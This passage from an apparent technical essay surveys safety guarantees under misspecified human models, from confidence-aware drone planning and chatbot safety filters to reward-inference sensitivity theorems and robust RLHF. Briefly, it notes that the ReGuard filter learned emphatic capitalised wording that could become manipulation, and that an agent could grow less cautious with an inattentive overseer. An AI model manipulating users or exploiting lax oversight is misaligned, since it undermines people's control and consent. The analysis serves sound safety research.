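Correcting a rating for what the rater couldn't see fits the first two roles well, since the designers want to know what an informed rater would have said. It is harder to justify when raters have the authority to decide. If designers replace the public's answer with their estimate of what an informed public would have said, they are making the decision themselves. They would do better to give the raters the missing information and ask again.

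## Assuming the human model may be wrong and limiting the harm

A belief model that corrects people's ratings can be wrong too, and its designers may discover the error only once the system is in use. Researchers who build robots that move among people have worked on this problem for years. Their robots use a model to predict what people will do and become more cautious when the predictions fail.

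This approach requires less of designers than the others do, because they need neither the right model of people nor a way to manage without one. The robot only has to detect that its model has failed, not work out why, so it can react within about a second, long before it could collect enough data to fit a better model. The caution also does little to reduce the robot's efficiency as long as people behave as the model predicts.

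### Confidence in the model as a number

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, study a small drone that crosses a room where a person is walking. The drone predicts the person's movements with the Boltzmann formula, giving a step a higher value the more directly it leads to a known destination. This model is incomplete because the person may be heading somewhere the drone doesn't know about, or may walk around a coffee spill that the drone can't see.

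Fisac and colleagues treat β as the drone's confidence in its model, not as a measure of how reliably the person chooses. Someone who walks around a spill is behaving sensibly, but their steps look random to a model that doesn't include the spill. The drone therefore assigns a probability to each of about ten values of β and updates these by Bayes' rule after every observed movement:

new belief in β ∝ P(observed movement | β) × old belief in β

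Suppose a person takes one-metre steps, each directly towards a distant goal, directly away from it, or to the left or right. The value of a step is the negative of the sum of the distance walked and the distance still to go, so a sidestep is worth about 1 less than a step towards the goal, and a step away is worth 2 less. The drone's model includes only β = 3 and β = 0.05, each with a starting probability of 50 percent.

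| Next step | If β = 3 | If β = 0.05 | Drone's first prediction | Prediction after one step left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the goal | 91% | 26% | 59% | 36% |
| Left | 5% | 25% | 15% | 22% |
| Right | 5% | 25% | 15% | 22% |
| Away from the goal | 0.2% | 24% | 12% | 20% |

A step to the left is about 5.5 times as likely under β = 0.05 as under β = 3, so seeing one lowers the probability the drone assigns to β = 3 from 50 to 15 percent. This makes its prediction spread out in every direction.

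The drone rejects any plan with more than a 1 percent chance of collision. At first, this rules out the space behind the person, because there is a 12 percent chance that the person will step that way. If the person took three steps towards the goal, the belief in β = 3 would rise to 98 percent and that chance would fall to 0.8 percent, so the drone could use the space. A single sidestep would then raise the chance to 3 percent and rule out the space again. The full method also lets the belief drift slowly back towards its starting point, so that older movements count for less.

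Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated the drone flying through each recording. They compared the adaptive planner with one that fixed β at 10 and one that fixed it at 0.05. All three performed about equally well when people walked straight to a known goal. When people walked around a coffee spill, the adaptive planner almost always kept a safe distance, while both fixed planners came closer to the person and took longer. When people walked to two known places and then to an unknown one, all three planners kept similar distances, but the adaptive planner was several seconds faster.

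Surprisingly, the planner with permanently low confidence was not the safest. The four-step example suggests a possible reason. With a low β, the model treats every step as a fresh random choice, so it gives four steps to the left in a row a probability of only 0.4 percent, which is below the drone's threshold. But people who are going somewhere often walk like that. Lowering confidence widens the prediction, but not enough to cover everything a person might do.

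The safety statement combines a worst-case bound on how far the drone strays from its planned path with a probability for where the person will be. The bound depends on the drone and the air around it. The probability holds only if the person moves as the model predicts at the current level of confidence.

The calculation is also optimistic. To save time, the drone uses the highest collision probability at any single moment as the probability for the whole flight. If the chance is 1 percent at each of ten moments, the chance for the flight could be as high as 10 percent. Constant replanning reduces the danger, but the statement doesn't include an estimate of the reduction. The method also assumes that the person doesn't react to the drone, and the people in the recordings could not have reacted to it.

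### Updating the assurance during operation

Later versions replace the simple walking model with richer ones. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses a model in which the person and the robot influence each other. The robot infers how well this model fits the person and uses this to decide which human movements its safety check must allow for. On real traffic data, the check was less restrictive than traditional methods.

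Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, add a confidence estimate to a neural network that predicts what other drivers will do. The network gives a range of likely steering and acceleration, which widens as confidence falls. The self-driving car then works out every position the other driver could reach within three seconds using controls in that range. Recalculating these positions each time would be too slow, so they train a second network in advance on a family of ranges. Querying it takes 0.0037 seconds.

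They tested the method on two manoeuvres that are rare in the predictor's training data. In one, a driver makes a U-turn from the far lane. In the other, a driver runs a stop sign while the cars nearby wait, so the predictor wrongly forecasts that this driver will wait too. The self-driving car approaches at 21 metres per second.

| Manoeuvre | Distance from the stop line when the car detects the danger, with confidence estimate | Without it |
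|---|---|---|
| U-turn | 52.46 m | 10.49 m |
| Running a stop sign | 47.8 m | 5.83 m |

The car needs about 22 metres to stop at its maximum braking of 10 m/s². It stopped comfortably in both cases with the confidence estimate and crashed in both without it.

Nakamura and Bansal still had to choose which movements the method guards against, and they tuned the lowest confidence value by hand to work well in these two scenarios. With their settings, the range for each control covers the middle 7.5 percent of the predicted distribution at full confidence and about 41 percent at the lowest confidence. The reachable positions cover more than these figures suggest, because the calculation lets the driver hold the most extreme control in the range for all three seconds. But the assurance doesn't cover a driver who turns more sharply than the range allows.

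Slow prediction limited the early demonstrations, in which robots moved slowly around at most two people. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) represent a person's possible futures as 8,192 simulated walkers and move them all at once on a graphics chip. A prediction ten steps ahead takes 0.008 seconds, so the system can make about 125 a second. A plain version on an ordinary processor takes 2.5 seconds, long enough for a person and a robot walking towards each other to close a gap of about six metres. With five people in the room and more possible destinations, the system still made 11 predictions a second.

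Lu and colleagues report that near-misses still occurred with faster prediction, and they attribute these to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and real people. They also noticed that people often changed course in response to the robot. Around several people, the robot was too cautious at first because the predicted positions filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues fixed this by having the model rule out fast movement for anyone standing still. That freed the robot to move, but it makes the prediction wrong when a standing person sets off quickly.

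In *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026) measured the drawbacks of such caution. They simulated 100 encounters in which a robot and a person approached each other head-on and the person passed on either side at random. They also ran 500 crowd simulations, using a model trained on data from real pedestrians.

| Safety margin | Collisions, one person | Goal reached, one person | Collisions, crowd | Goal reached, crowd |
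|---|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance for human uncertainty | 16% | 100% | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed wide margin | 0% | 14% | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Margin that adapts to the situation | 2% | 78% | 3.0% | 84.8% |

With one person, the fixed margin prevented every collision but usually kept the robot from making progress. In crowds, the robot collided more and made less progress with the fixed margin than with the adaptive one. These results are good evidence for adapting the margin, although the pedestrians in the training data had never met a robot.

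An adaptive system also needs a reliable sign that its model is wrong, and the model's own uncertainty may not provide one. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, simulated a car that entered a slippery patch where it moved 1.5 times as fast as its model predicted. One existing safety method compares the predictions of several networks and treats disagreement as a warning, but the predictions stayed in agreement until the car crashed. Cao and Bansal's method compares each prediction with the next observation and plans for the worst state within a radius that grows with recent errors. With this method, the car turned away in time. The method offers no formal safety guarantee, and it can react only after a prediction has failed.

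Certification can also account explicitly for errors in what the robot learns about a person. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026) does this for safety filters that learn about people as they run. In simulated driving, its method could certify a much less restrictive filter than a standard method could.

### From pedestrians to conversations

In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) extend these ideas to systems such as chatbots. They describe a conversation as a game in which the AI's messages affect what the person does next, and therefore what can happen later. Safety means that the person's critical needs, such as avoiding injury or financial ruin, are always met. The AI can't see the person's thoughts or know what they will do, so its designers specify a set of human responses under which safety must hold. This set can depend on the conversation so far.

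An imaginary adversary then picks the worst responses in the set. If ℓ measures how far the situation is from a failure and is negative once a failure has occurred, the safety value of a situation z is

V(z) = max over AI strategies, min over allowed human responses, of the lowest ℓ reached at any time

The AI can keep the person safe starting from z exactly when V(z) is at least zero. It doesn't need to know how likely each of the person's responses is. Bajcsy and Fisac see this as an advantage for people who behave unusually, because the system has to protect them too.

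In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. If the chatbot just mentions a bowl, the child may put a metal one in the microwave. Each row of the next table adds one more kind of child to the set.

| The set also includes a child who | "Use a bowl" | "Use a microwave-safe bowl" | "Wait for an adult" |
|---|---|---|---|
| already knows which bowls are suitable | Safe | Safe | Safe |
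| follows the words but may pick any bowl that fits them | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |
| overlooks part of the advice | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| uses the microwave whatever the chatbot writes | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

A chatbot that always played this game would be safe but not very useful. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore propose a safety filter, a mechanism from control engineering that lets the ordinary AI act and overrides it only when necessary. The filter has a fallback strategy that aims only to avoid failure, a monitor that checks whether the fallback could still keep the person safe after a proposed action, and a rule that replaces any action that fails the check. "Use a bowl" would fail the check, and the filter could change it to "use a microwave-safe bowl".

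Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if the monitor is accurate and the conversation starts in a state from which the fallback works, the system never enters a failure state, whatever the underlying AI proposes. The theorem requires the person's responses to stay within the assumed set, and it counts a state as a failure only if the AI itself recognises it as a possible failure. If a chatbot insults someone without registering it, the theorem still holds. They also expect filters built from learned components to offer only statistical assurances, which leave room for rare disasters.

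### A filter for language-model agents

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built such a filter, called ReGuard, from a language model with one billion parameters. They trained its monitor and fallback together in simulators, using eventual outcomes, such as a crash or an overspent budget, as the training signal. Most guardrails for language models just block an output that looks dangerous, but doing nothing can itself be dangerous when an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle.

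In the first task, a language model steered a simulated car past two obstacles using text descriptions. ReGuard's fallback, driving on its own, reached the goal safely in 77.3 percent of runs and failed in 18.8 percent. A controller with access to the car's exact position succeeded in 85.2 percent, and the best general-purpose model in the comparison, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, succeeded in 39.5 percent. ReGuard's monitor identified as unsafe only 56 percent of the actions from which its own fallback could not recover. This is a serious gap because Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem needs an accurate monitor.

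The second task was to keep a shopping cart under $50 by removing at most five items before checkout. ReGuard and the much larger GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and the model ReGuard was made from succeeded with five, but eight carts are too few to establish much.

Only the third task involved a user, a driver played by another language model. The driver controlled the car, and ReGuard gave advice when the driver's intended action looked unsafe. One version of the driver had no special instructions, and the other took advice only if it seemed urgent.

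| Simulated driver | Reached the goal alone | With ReGuard | Failed alone | With ReGuard | Steps at which ReGuard intervened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 44.9% | 64.2% | 54.7% | 25.4% | 62.1% |
| Listens only to urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 67.8% | 57.1% | 72.4% |

The advice helped, but the driver who needed convincing still failed in more than half of the runs. ReGuard also had an advantage it wouldn't have in practice, because its prompt contained the correct steering action and it only had to get the driver to take it. It learned to stress the danger and write the instruction in capitals. That is reasonable near an obstacle, but a filter that learns which words make people comply also learns how to manipulate them.

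ReGuard learned from the simulated driver's responses, without an adversary choosing the worst response from a set, so the experiment doesn't test the central idea of Bajcsy and Fisac's game. The results therefore depend on how closely the simulated driver resembles real drivers. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and they acknowledge that reliable simulators don't yet exist for many of the tasks agents do.

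### Where the comparison with pedestrians breaks down

A pedestrian who walks at one metre per second will be within three metres of where they started after three seconds, whatever they are thinking. Nakamura and Bansal likewise cap the other driver's acceleration at 10 m/s². Even these physical limits can be too loose to be useful. The room in Fisac and colleagues' experiment was 3.66 metres wide, so a drone that avoided everywhere the person could reach in three seconds would have had almost nowhere to fly.

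An overseer's misunderstandings have no limit comparable to a person's top walking speed. An office worker who reads "the supplier's files are archived" might think that the agent has made a backup, deleted the originals, closed the account or ended the contract, and each belief could lead to a different harmful instruction. Designers can list the misunderstandings they think of, but without such a limit they can't tell whether the list is complete.

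If the set is too wide, the office agent becomes useless. If it includes a user who approves everything unread, the filter must block every action that would do harm if no one reviewed it, including most payments and many emails. If it also includes a user who might misread any message and act on it, the agent can hardly report its results.

If the set of human models is narrow, the guarantee again depends on the overseer fitting one of them. *Safety Game* (2025) selects a chatbot's answers on the assumption that the user's intentions are either benign or adversarial, and it keeps a safe answer in reserve. This is a sensible way to handle malicious requests, but the two categories may not cover a well-meaning user who misunderstands the answer, because designers tend to imagine benign users as competent. A safety argument that leaves such users out depends on there being none, much as the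 off-switch theorem depends on the human being rational.

Robots avoid this dilemma by adjusting the set as they watch people, which is harder to do with overseers. Fisac and colleagues' equipment measured each walker's position about 235 times a second, so a wrong prediction showed up almost immediately. An office agent may not find out that a prediction was wrong until a week later, if ever. Tests with other overseers before release can reveal some of these errors, but they can't replace the observations missing during use.

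An agent's observations can also mislead it. Suppose its model predicts that an attentive user will approve 97 percent of requests, and that if the model is worthless, the chance of approval is 50 percent. If the agent initially considers these two possibilities equally likely, ten approvals in a row will make it 99.9 percent confident in its model. But a user who has stopped reading the requests would produce the same ten approvals. The method that makes a drone back away from an unpredictable walker would make this agent less cautious with an inattentive overseer, because inattention makes people easier to predict. The designers could add an inattentive user to the model, but only if they anticipated this failure.

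A drone can be cautious by keeping its distance from a person it can't predict, but an agent that doubts its model of its user would normally ask more questions. That relies on the same user and tires them further. A better fallback would not need an answer. For example, the agent could save a draft, delay a payment or work on a copy of a file. Hard-coded shutdown doesn't need an answer either, though it may leave a task half done.

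Filters therefore transfer best to harms that a system can measure without interpreting what anyone wants. A $50 limit works whether or not the user reads the requests, as long as someone chose the right limit. The client list from the office example is a harder case. Sending it to a supplier can't be undone, and whether doing so counts as a failure depends on what the user wanted.

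## How much damage a small error in the model does

Whether sending the client list counts as harm depends on what the user wanted, which an agent has to infer from what the user does. That inference relies on a model of how wants lead to actions, and any such model is at least slightly wrong. If small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inference, designers can make a system safer by improving the model. But if a tiny error can reverse the inference, a better model may not give a better guarantee, which strengthens the case for keeping human models out of the guarantee.

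### A tiny difference in behaviour and a large error

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one theorem for each possibility. They describe what a person wants by parameters θ, such as how strongly an office worker prefers morning meetings. A person with true parameters θ* follows a policy π*, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The learner assumes a slightly different policy, π̃, and chooses the parameters θ̃ that make the observed actions most likely. The gap between real and assumed behaviour is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

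D = Σ_a π*(a) · log(π*(a) / π̃(a))

D is zero if the model gives every action its true probability, and it grows as the person does things the model considers unlikely.

The pessimistic theorem applies when people choose from a continuous range, such as amounts of money or steering angles. For any model, any set of observations and any ε above zero, there is a possible person whose behaviour diverges from the model by less than ε, but for whom the learner's squared error in the parameters is more than half the largest possible. This doesn't require unlikely observations, because each observed action is the one this person was most likely to take.

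Suppose a worker uses a slider to set a spending limit between $0 and $100, and chooses $80. In the agent's model, a cautious worker has a 0.05 percent chance of choosing an amount within five cents of $80, and a relaxed worker has a 0.15 percent chance, so the agent favours "relaxed" by three to one. But because of a quirk that the model leaves out, a cautious worker's real chance is 0.2 percent, which makes the choice weak evidence of caution. The model's divergence from a cautious worker's behaviour is only about 0.0013. If the quirk covered a narrower range around $80, the divergence would be even smaller, and the inference would be just as wrong.

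Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirks would have to coincide exactly with the actions the learner happened to see. People do choose default settings and round numbers unusually often, but these spikes are usually large enough for designers to notice when they compare the model with people's behaviour.

### When the error stays in proportion

The optimistic theorem bounds the average error:

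E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · E_s[D]

The left-hand side is the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters, averaged over the data sets the person might produce. On the right, E_s[D] is the divergence averaged over the situations s that the person encounters, so errors about situations that never arise add nothing to it. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. If you plot the logarithm of an action's probability against θ, the curve must bend downwards everywhere, at a rate of at least c.

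With unlimited data, the learner chooses the parameters that make the person's actions least surprising on average. At the true parameters, the average surprise is at most D above this minimum. Because the surprise curve bends upwards at a rate of at least c, moving a distance d from its lowest point adds at least (c/2)·d². The true parameters are therefore at most √(2D/c) away from the ones the learner chooses, which gives the bound.

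Suppose θ measures how much the worker prefers mornings, from −2 to 2, and the agent assumes Boltzmann-rational choice with β = 1. Then c is about 0.105. Under that assumption, a worker with θ* = 1 would choose mornings 73 percent of the time. The worker actually chooses them 70 percent of the time, so D is about 0.0024. The theorem limits the error in the agent's estimate of θ to about 0.21. The agent infers 0.85, an error of 0.15.

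The bound is much weaker if preferences can be strong. If θ could lie anywhere between −10 and 10, c would fall to about 0.00005, and the same divergence would allow an error of about 10. Someone with a very strong preference nearly always makes the same choice, so it is hard to tell from their behaviour how strong the preference is. Here, as in Lang and colleagues' bound for errors in belief models, an error "in proportion" can still be enormous if the constant is large.

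Log-concavity can also fail completely. It requires that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it doesn't become more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a counterexample on a three-by-three grid, where the value of moving up from the centre is the larger of θ and 10 − θ. Moving up is the best choice if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Someone who moves up might therefore have either a low or a high θ, and a small error in the model can switch the learner's inference from one to the other. Hong and colleagues warn that designers who rely on the bound where its condition fails could get catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it.

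They also derive bounds for particular biases. If a person discounts future rewards at a rate γ* and the learner assumes γ̃, the average divergence is at most

2·|A|·R_max·|γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions and R_max the largest reward. This grows in proportion to the error, but the numbers are discouraging. With five actions, a top reward of 3, and rates of 0.98 and 0.97, the bound on the divergence is 500. In the grid experiment with roughly these values, the squared error in the reward could never exceed 9, so the formula rules nothing out.

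### What the experiments add

The experiments by Hong and colleagues are more encouraging than the formulas. In three grid worlds of eight by four squares, a simulated person tried to reach a goal worth 3, past lava and a closer stopping point worth 1. Each move had a 30 percent chance of going astray. The person either underestimated this risk or cared too little about later rewards. The learner assumed neither bias and had to choose the goal's value from 64 possibilities between 1 and 4. For both biases, small divergences went with small errors in the inferred value.

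The result was the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner received 10,000 observations and had to infer which of 32 horizontal positions the pad was in. Some simulated pilots misjudged how much the engines would accelerate the craft, and others had not finished learning to fly.

To test this with human data, Hong and colleagues had ten people play a simplified version and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers started with a near-perfect pilot as the learner's model and mixed in more and more of the human policy. The inferred position improved as the model came closer to the human policy, and there was no sign that a small model error caused a terrible inference.

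This is good evidence that the adversarial case is rare in such tasks. But in every experiment the learner already knew everything about what the person wanted except a single number, whereas an office agent has more to learn.

### How a wrong discount rate can reverse the inference

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a far more pessimistic conclusion. They let the learner consider every possible reward function and measure errors by how the inferred function ranks policies. The distance between two reward functions is 0 if they rank all policies the same way, 1 if they rank them in opposite orders, and about 0.5 if they are unrelated.

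The Boltzmann model guarantees an error of at most ε only for people who behave exactly as a Boltzmann-rational person would with a reward function within ε of their own. It therefore tolerates a departure from Boltzmann rationality only if the departure looks like a small change in what the person wants. Many ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong discount rate, don't meet this condition.

Suppose a worker can hand in a rough report now, worth 1, or spend today preparing and hand in a good report tomorrow, worth 2. The worker values tomorrow's rewards at 95 percent of today's, so waiting is worth 1.9. The agent assumes the worker values them at 90 percent. It correctly infers from how often the worker waits that waiting is worth 0.9 more than handing in the rough report. It then looks for rewards that would explain this difference.

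| | Hand in now | Prepare today | Hand in tomorrow | Value of waiting at 90% | Value of waiting at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.90 |
| Explanation A | 1 | 0 | 2.11 | 1.90 | 2.01 |
| Explanation B | 1 | 36 | −37.89 | 1.90 | 0.01 |

A and B explain the worker's behaviour equally well. If the agent settles on B and later plans for the worker at the correct rate, it will hand in the rough report, the opposite of what the worker wants. A smaller error in the discount rate doesn't remove the problem, because an explanation with larger numbers has the same effect. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the assumed rate rules out a guarantee of a distance below 0.5 in every environment where actions make a difference.

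Many reward functions always fit the same behaviour. This is harmless when the discount rate is correct, because all the functions that fit a Boltzmann-rational person rank policies in the same way. If the rate is wrong, it matters which one the learner picks. Skalse and Abate prove that the same is true when the learner is slightly wrong about how the person's actions affect the world. A more accurate rate may not be enough, because people probably don't discount at a constant rate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite extensive research indicating that hyperbolic discounting, which is steep at first and then flattens out, describes people better.

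By contrast, an error of any size in the Boltzmann model's β leaves the order of the inferred values unchanged, given unlimited data. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows this, and Milli and colleagues also found it. The unchanged order doesn't help a robot that has to decide whether to ask, since Neth's Rob stops asking once he thinks Alice errs more than 1.2 percent of the time.

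### Why the theorems don't contradict each other

Hong and colleagues bound the error that a wrong discount rate can cause, while Skalse and Abate prove that no useful guarantee exists in that case. Both results are right, because Hong and colleagues assume that only one set of parameters fits the data best. If the agent in the report example knew that preparation had no value in itself, it would rule out explanation B and infer that a good report is worth 2.11, which is a modest error.

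Designers can sometimes restrict the possible rewards like this, but the restriction has to match what the worker actually values. If the worker enjoys preparing, an agent that assumes preparation has no value in itself will attribute the enjoyment to the finished report. It will then get the worker's wishes wrong whenever someone else does the preparation.

The papers also measure errors differently. Take a worker who chooses between morning and afternoon meetings.

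| True preference for mornings | Inferred preference | Squared parameter error | Distance by ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.0004 | 1 |

In the top row, the agent greatly exaggerates the preference but always picks the right meeting. In the bottom row, it always picks the wrong one, though the worker hardly cares. A worker with the true preference in the bottom row would choose mornings 50.25 percent of the time, and a worker with the inferred preference would do so 49.75 percent of the time, so almost any error in the model could make the agent confuse the two. Skalse and Abate use such pairs to explain why no continuous model of behaviour is robust to small changes in what people do. They admit that near-indifference isn't very worrying by itself, but prove that requiring rewards to have a fixed size doesn't solve the problem, because a reward function can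 still contain large numbers that almost cancel out, as in explanation B.

The results also differ in whether they cover the average or the worst case. Hong and colleagues' bound is an average over the data a person is likely to produce. Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness fails if the learner could confuse even one pair of reward functions, however odd. Skalse and Abate suggest a compromise for designers who know which reward functions are likely. If a set of reward functions contains the true one with 99 percent probability, the learner searches only that set, and the model is robust within it, then the guarantee holds with 99 percent probability.

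Neither result yet lets a designer guarantee how an agent will behave. Hong and colleagues prove that a better model lowers the upper bound on the average parameter error. But they point out that some environments amplify small errors in the reward, so their theorem doesn't limit the harm an agent does when it acts on what it has inferred. Skalse and Abate's distance does limit that harm, because the loss from following the inferred reward function is at most proportional to the distance. However, designers can't guarantee a small distance without ruling out most reward functions in advance.

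### Options the person did not have

The damage also varies widely between kinds of error, which average results don't show. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies learners that are wrong about which options a person was choosing from. In its example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper ones. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

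This mistake is easy to make in office software. Suppose a dialog box offers only "send now" and "send later", and a user who doesn't want to send the message at all picks "send later". If the agent believes the alternative was "don't send", it takes the choice as evidence that the user wants the message sent, although the choice contains no information about that. If the agent starts out 50 percent confident that the user wants the message sent, assumes β = 1, and thinks sending is worth either 1 or −1 to the user, one such choice raises its confidence to 73 percent, and three raise it to 95 percent.

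Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grid worlds. They measured regret, which is how much worse the robot did than if it had known the person's real options. Negative regret means the error happened to help.

| Options the robot assumed | Did the person have the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| All the real ones and some others | Yes | −0.04 |
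| Some of the real ones and some others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All the real ones and some others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of the real ones and some others | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors didn't change what the robot did. The average in the last row is high because of a few disasters, the worst of which had a regret of 24.7. These can happen when the person's choice is the worst of the options the robot considers. In one case, the person could choose only between two bad routes through lava and took the slightly less bad one. The robot compared it with shorter routes that crossed less lava and concluded that the person liked long journeys and lava.

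Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, because a set that includes all the person's real alternatives is less likely to make the chosen one look like the worst. This lowers the risk but doesn't remove it. In a more realistic test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal and overlooked a route that avoided the lava altogether, which led to a loss of 0.67 for the robot.

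A designer can do better in software by recording which buttons were on the screen. The designer can then guarantee that the agent won't draw conclusions from options that were never displayed, but the agent still can't be sure which of the displayed options the user noticed.

### Biased people and people who teach

A learner that treats a biased person as merely noisy can do worse than one that learns nothing. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an illusion of control. In 20 small random environments, a learner watched their behavior and tried to identify their reward function from 64 candidates. When it assumed Boltzmann rationality, which treats mistakes as noise, its conclusions were often less accurate than its initial beliefs.

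In one grid example, a person walks to a small nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A Boltzmann learner assumes they saw both and infers that the nearby reward is almost as good. More observations of the same person would make it more confident in this error, and so less likely to ask.

For Chan and colleagues' learner, getting the kind of bias right was often enough, even if the learner was wrong about the bias's strength. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem about discount rates because the learner chose among 64 simple reward functions, so it couldn't pick an explanation like B in the report example.

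A bias can even help a learner infer what people want, if the learner models it correctly. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so their behaviour revealed almost nothing about which one they had. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently depending on how much they cared about speed. A learner that correctly modelled their short-sightedness gained about half of the available information about the reward function.

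Chan and colleagues studied simulated people, so their results don't show how biased real overseers are. The results do undermine the common claim that the Boltzmann formula is a safe default when designers know little about the overseer. A designer who knows what kind of bias the overseer has can promise better inferences than the default would give, but that knowledge must come from a source other than the behaviour the learner is meant to explain.

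A learner can also be wrong about whether someone is trying to teach it. Smitha Milli and Anca Dragan have studied this error, and Freedman and colleagues list it, along with wrong option sets, as a way for a robot to misunderstand a person. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's block-shape example, much depends on the direction of the mistake. If the robot starts with even odds and takes a teacher literally, it becomes only 67 percent confident in the right shape, which is less than it should be. If it mistakes someone for a teacher, it can become completely sure of the wrong shape.

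Taking people literally is therefore the safer mistake here, because it can still be corrected unless the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape.

### Feedback that is wrong in a hidden share of cases

Raters can be reliable on most questions and misleading on a few, and designers may not know which. Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tries to work out how many ratings it takes to overcome this. A share α of cases is hard. There are two possible worlds, which differ only in which of two actions is better in the hard cases, and γ is what the learner loses by picking the wrong one there. In hard cases, the ratings lean away from 50–50 by ε. After n comparisons, the loss in the worse of the two worlds is at least

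(γ/4) · exp(−n·α·κ), where κ = 4ε·artanh(2ε)

If 1 percent of cases are hard and ratings lean 60–40, κ is about 0.081. The learner then needs at least about 4,000 comparisons to reduce the loss to 1 percent of γ. Gaikwad also argues that the problem becomes manageable if something flags the hard cases. About 230 ratings of flagged cases would be enough, though finding those cases would mean going through about 23,000.

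These figures hold if raters in hard cases are unreliable but still choose the better action 60 percent of the time. But Gaikwad's definition of biased feedback undermines the argument, because it has raters favour the better action in one world and the worse action in the other. Suppose the first of two actions is better in one world and the second is better in the other, but raters choose the first 60 percent of the time in both. The ratings then have the same distribution in both worlds, so the learner can't work out which world it is in, however many ratings it gets and even if the hard cases are flagged.

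The lower bound is still true, but it is much too optimistic about biased feedback. A designer could use the formula to promise that enough ratings will overcome noise in rare cases, but systematic bias calls for a different kind of evidence, such as expert checks of a sample of hard cases against the facts. This matches Lang and Forré's finding that raters who never spot a vulnerability provide no information about how much they would mind one.

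### Training against an uncertain score

Even if a reward model is accurate on average, training can make its errors matter more by favouring answers that the reward model scores too highly. The score can keep rising after the real quality has started to fall. Robust methods are designed to prevent this by accounting for errors in the score.

Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that the true average preferences of users lie within a distance δ of the learned scores for each prompt. An older approach, distributionally robust optimisation, chooses the policy with the best value in the worst case. Wang and colleagues instead minimise the worst-case regret, the gap between the policy and the best one for the same true preferences. If p_i is the probability of giving answer i and r_i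 is its score, the worst-case regret in the version they use for training is

δ + max_i(r_i − δ·p_i) − Σ_i p_i·r_i

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers with scores of 1 and 0.6, and the scores may be wrong by a total of δ = 1.

| Policy | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always give the higher-scoring answer | 0 | 0.6 |
| Give it 70% of the time | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Give it 50% of the time | 0.3 | 0.7 |

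Ordinary RLHF always gives the higher-scoring answer. The older robust method gives it 50 percent of the time, which ignores the scores. Minimising regret gives it 70 percent of the time, which hedges against errors but still makes some use of the scores. If δ were below 0.4, the scores could not be wrong by enough to change which answer is better, and minimising regret would always give the higher-scoring one.

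Wang and colleagues used a separate "gold" reward model to stand in for people's true preferences. Their method reached a peak gold score of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard training methods, and 0.79 for the older robust method. Blanket pessimism did worse than caution that still used the model, as it did with the drone that always had low confidence in its model of people.

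With this method, a designer could promise that no other policy has a lower worst-case regret, as long as the true preferences are within δ of the scores. The proof also assumes that the policy can choose its answer to each prompt independently, which a language model with shared parameters can only approximate.

Choosing δ is the harder problem. In the version used for training, δ limits the total error over all possible answers to a prompt. That suits a reward model that badly overrates one strange answer better than it suits an overseer's systematic mistakes, which affect many answers at once. If raters overrate confident answers by 0.1 each, and a prompt has a thousand possible confident answers, the total error is 100. A δ that large would make the policy choose almost at random, but with a smaller one the guarantee would not cover the raters' bias.

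## Whether the right overseer model can be learned from data

Designers could choose δ more easily if they knew what mistakes their raters make, and a system could perhaps learn this for itself. With enough data, a capable system should predict its overseers very accurately, but it can predict exactly what people will do and still be completely wrong about what they want.

### Opposite wants, same behaviour

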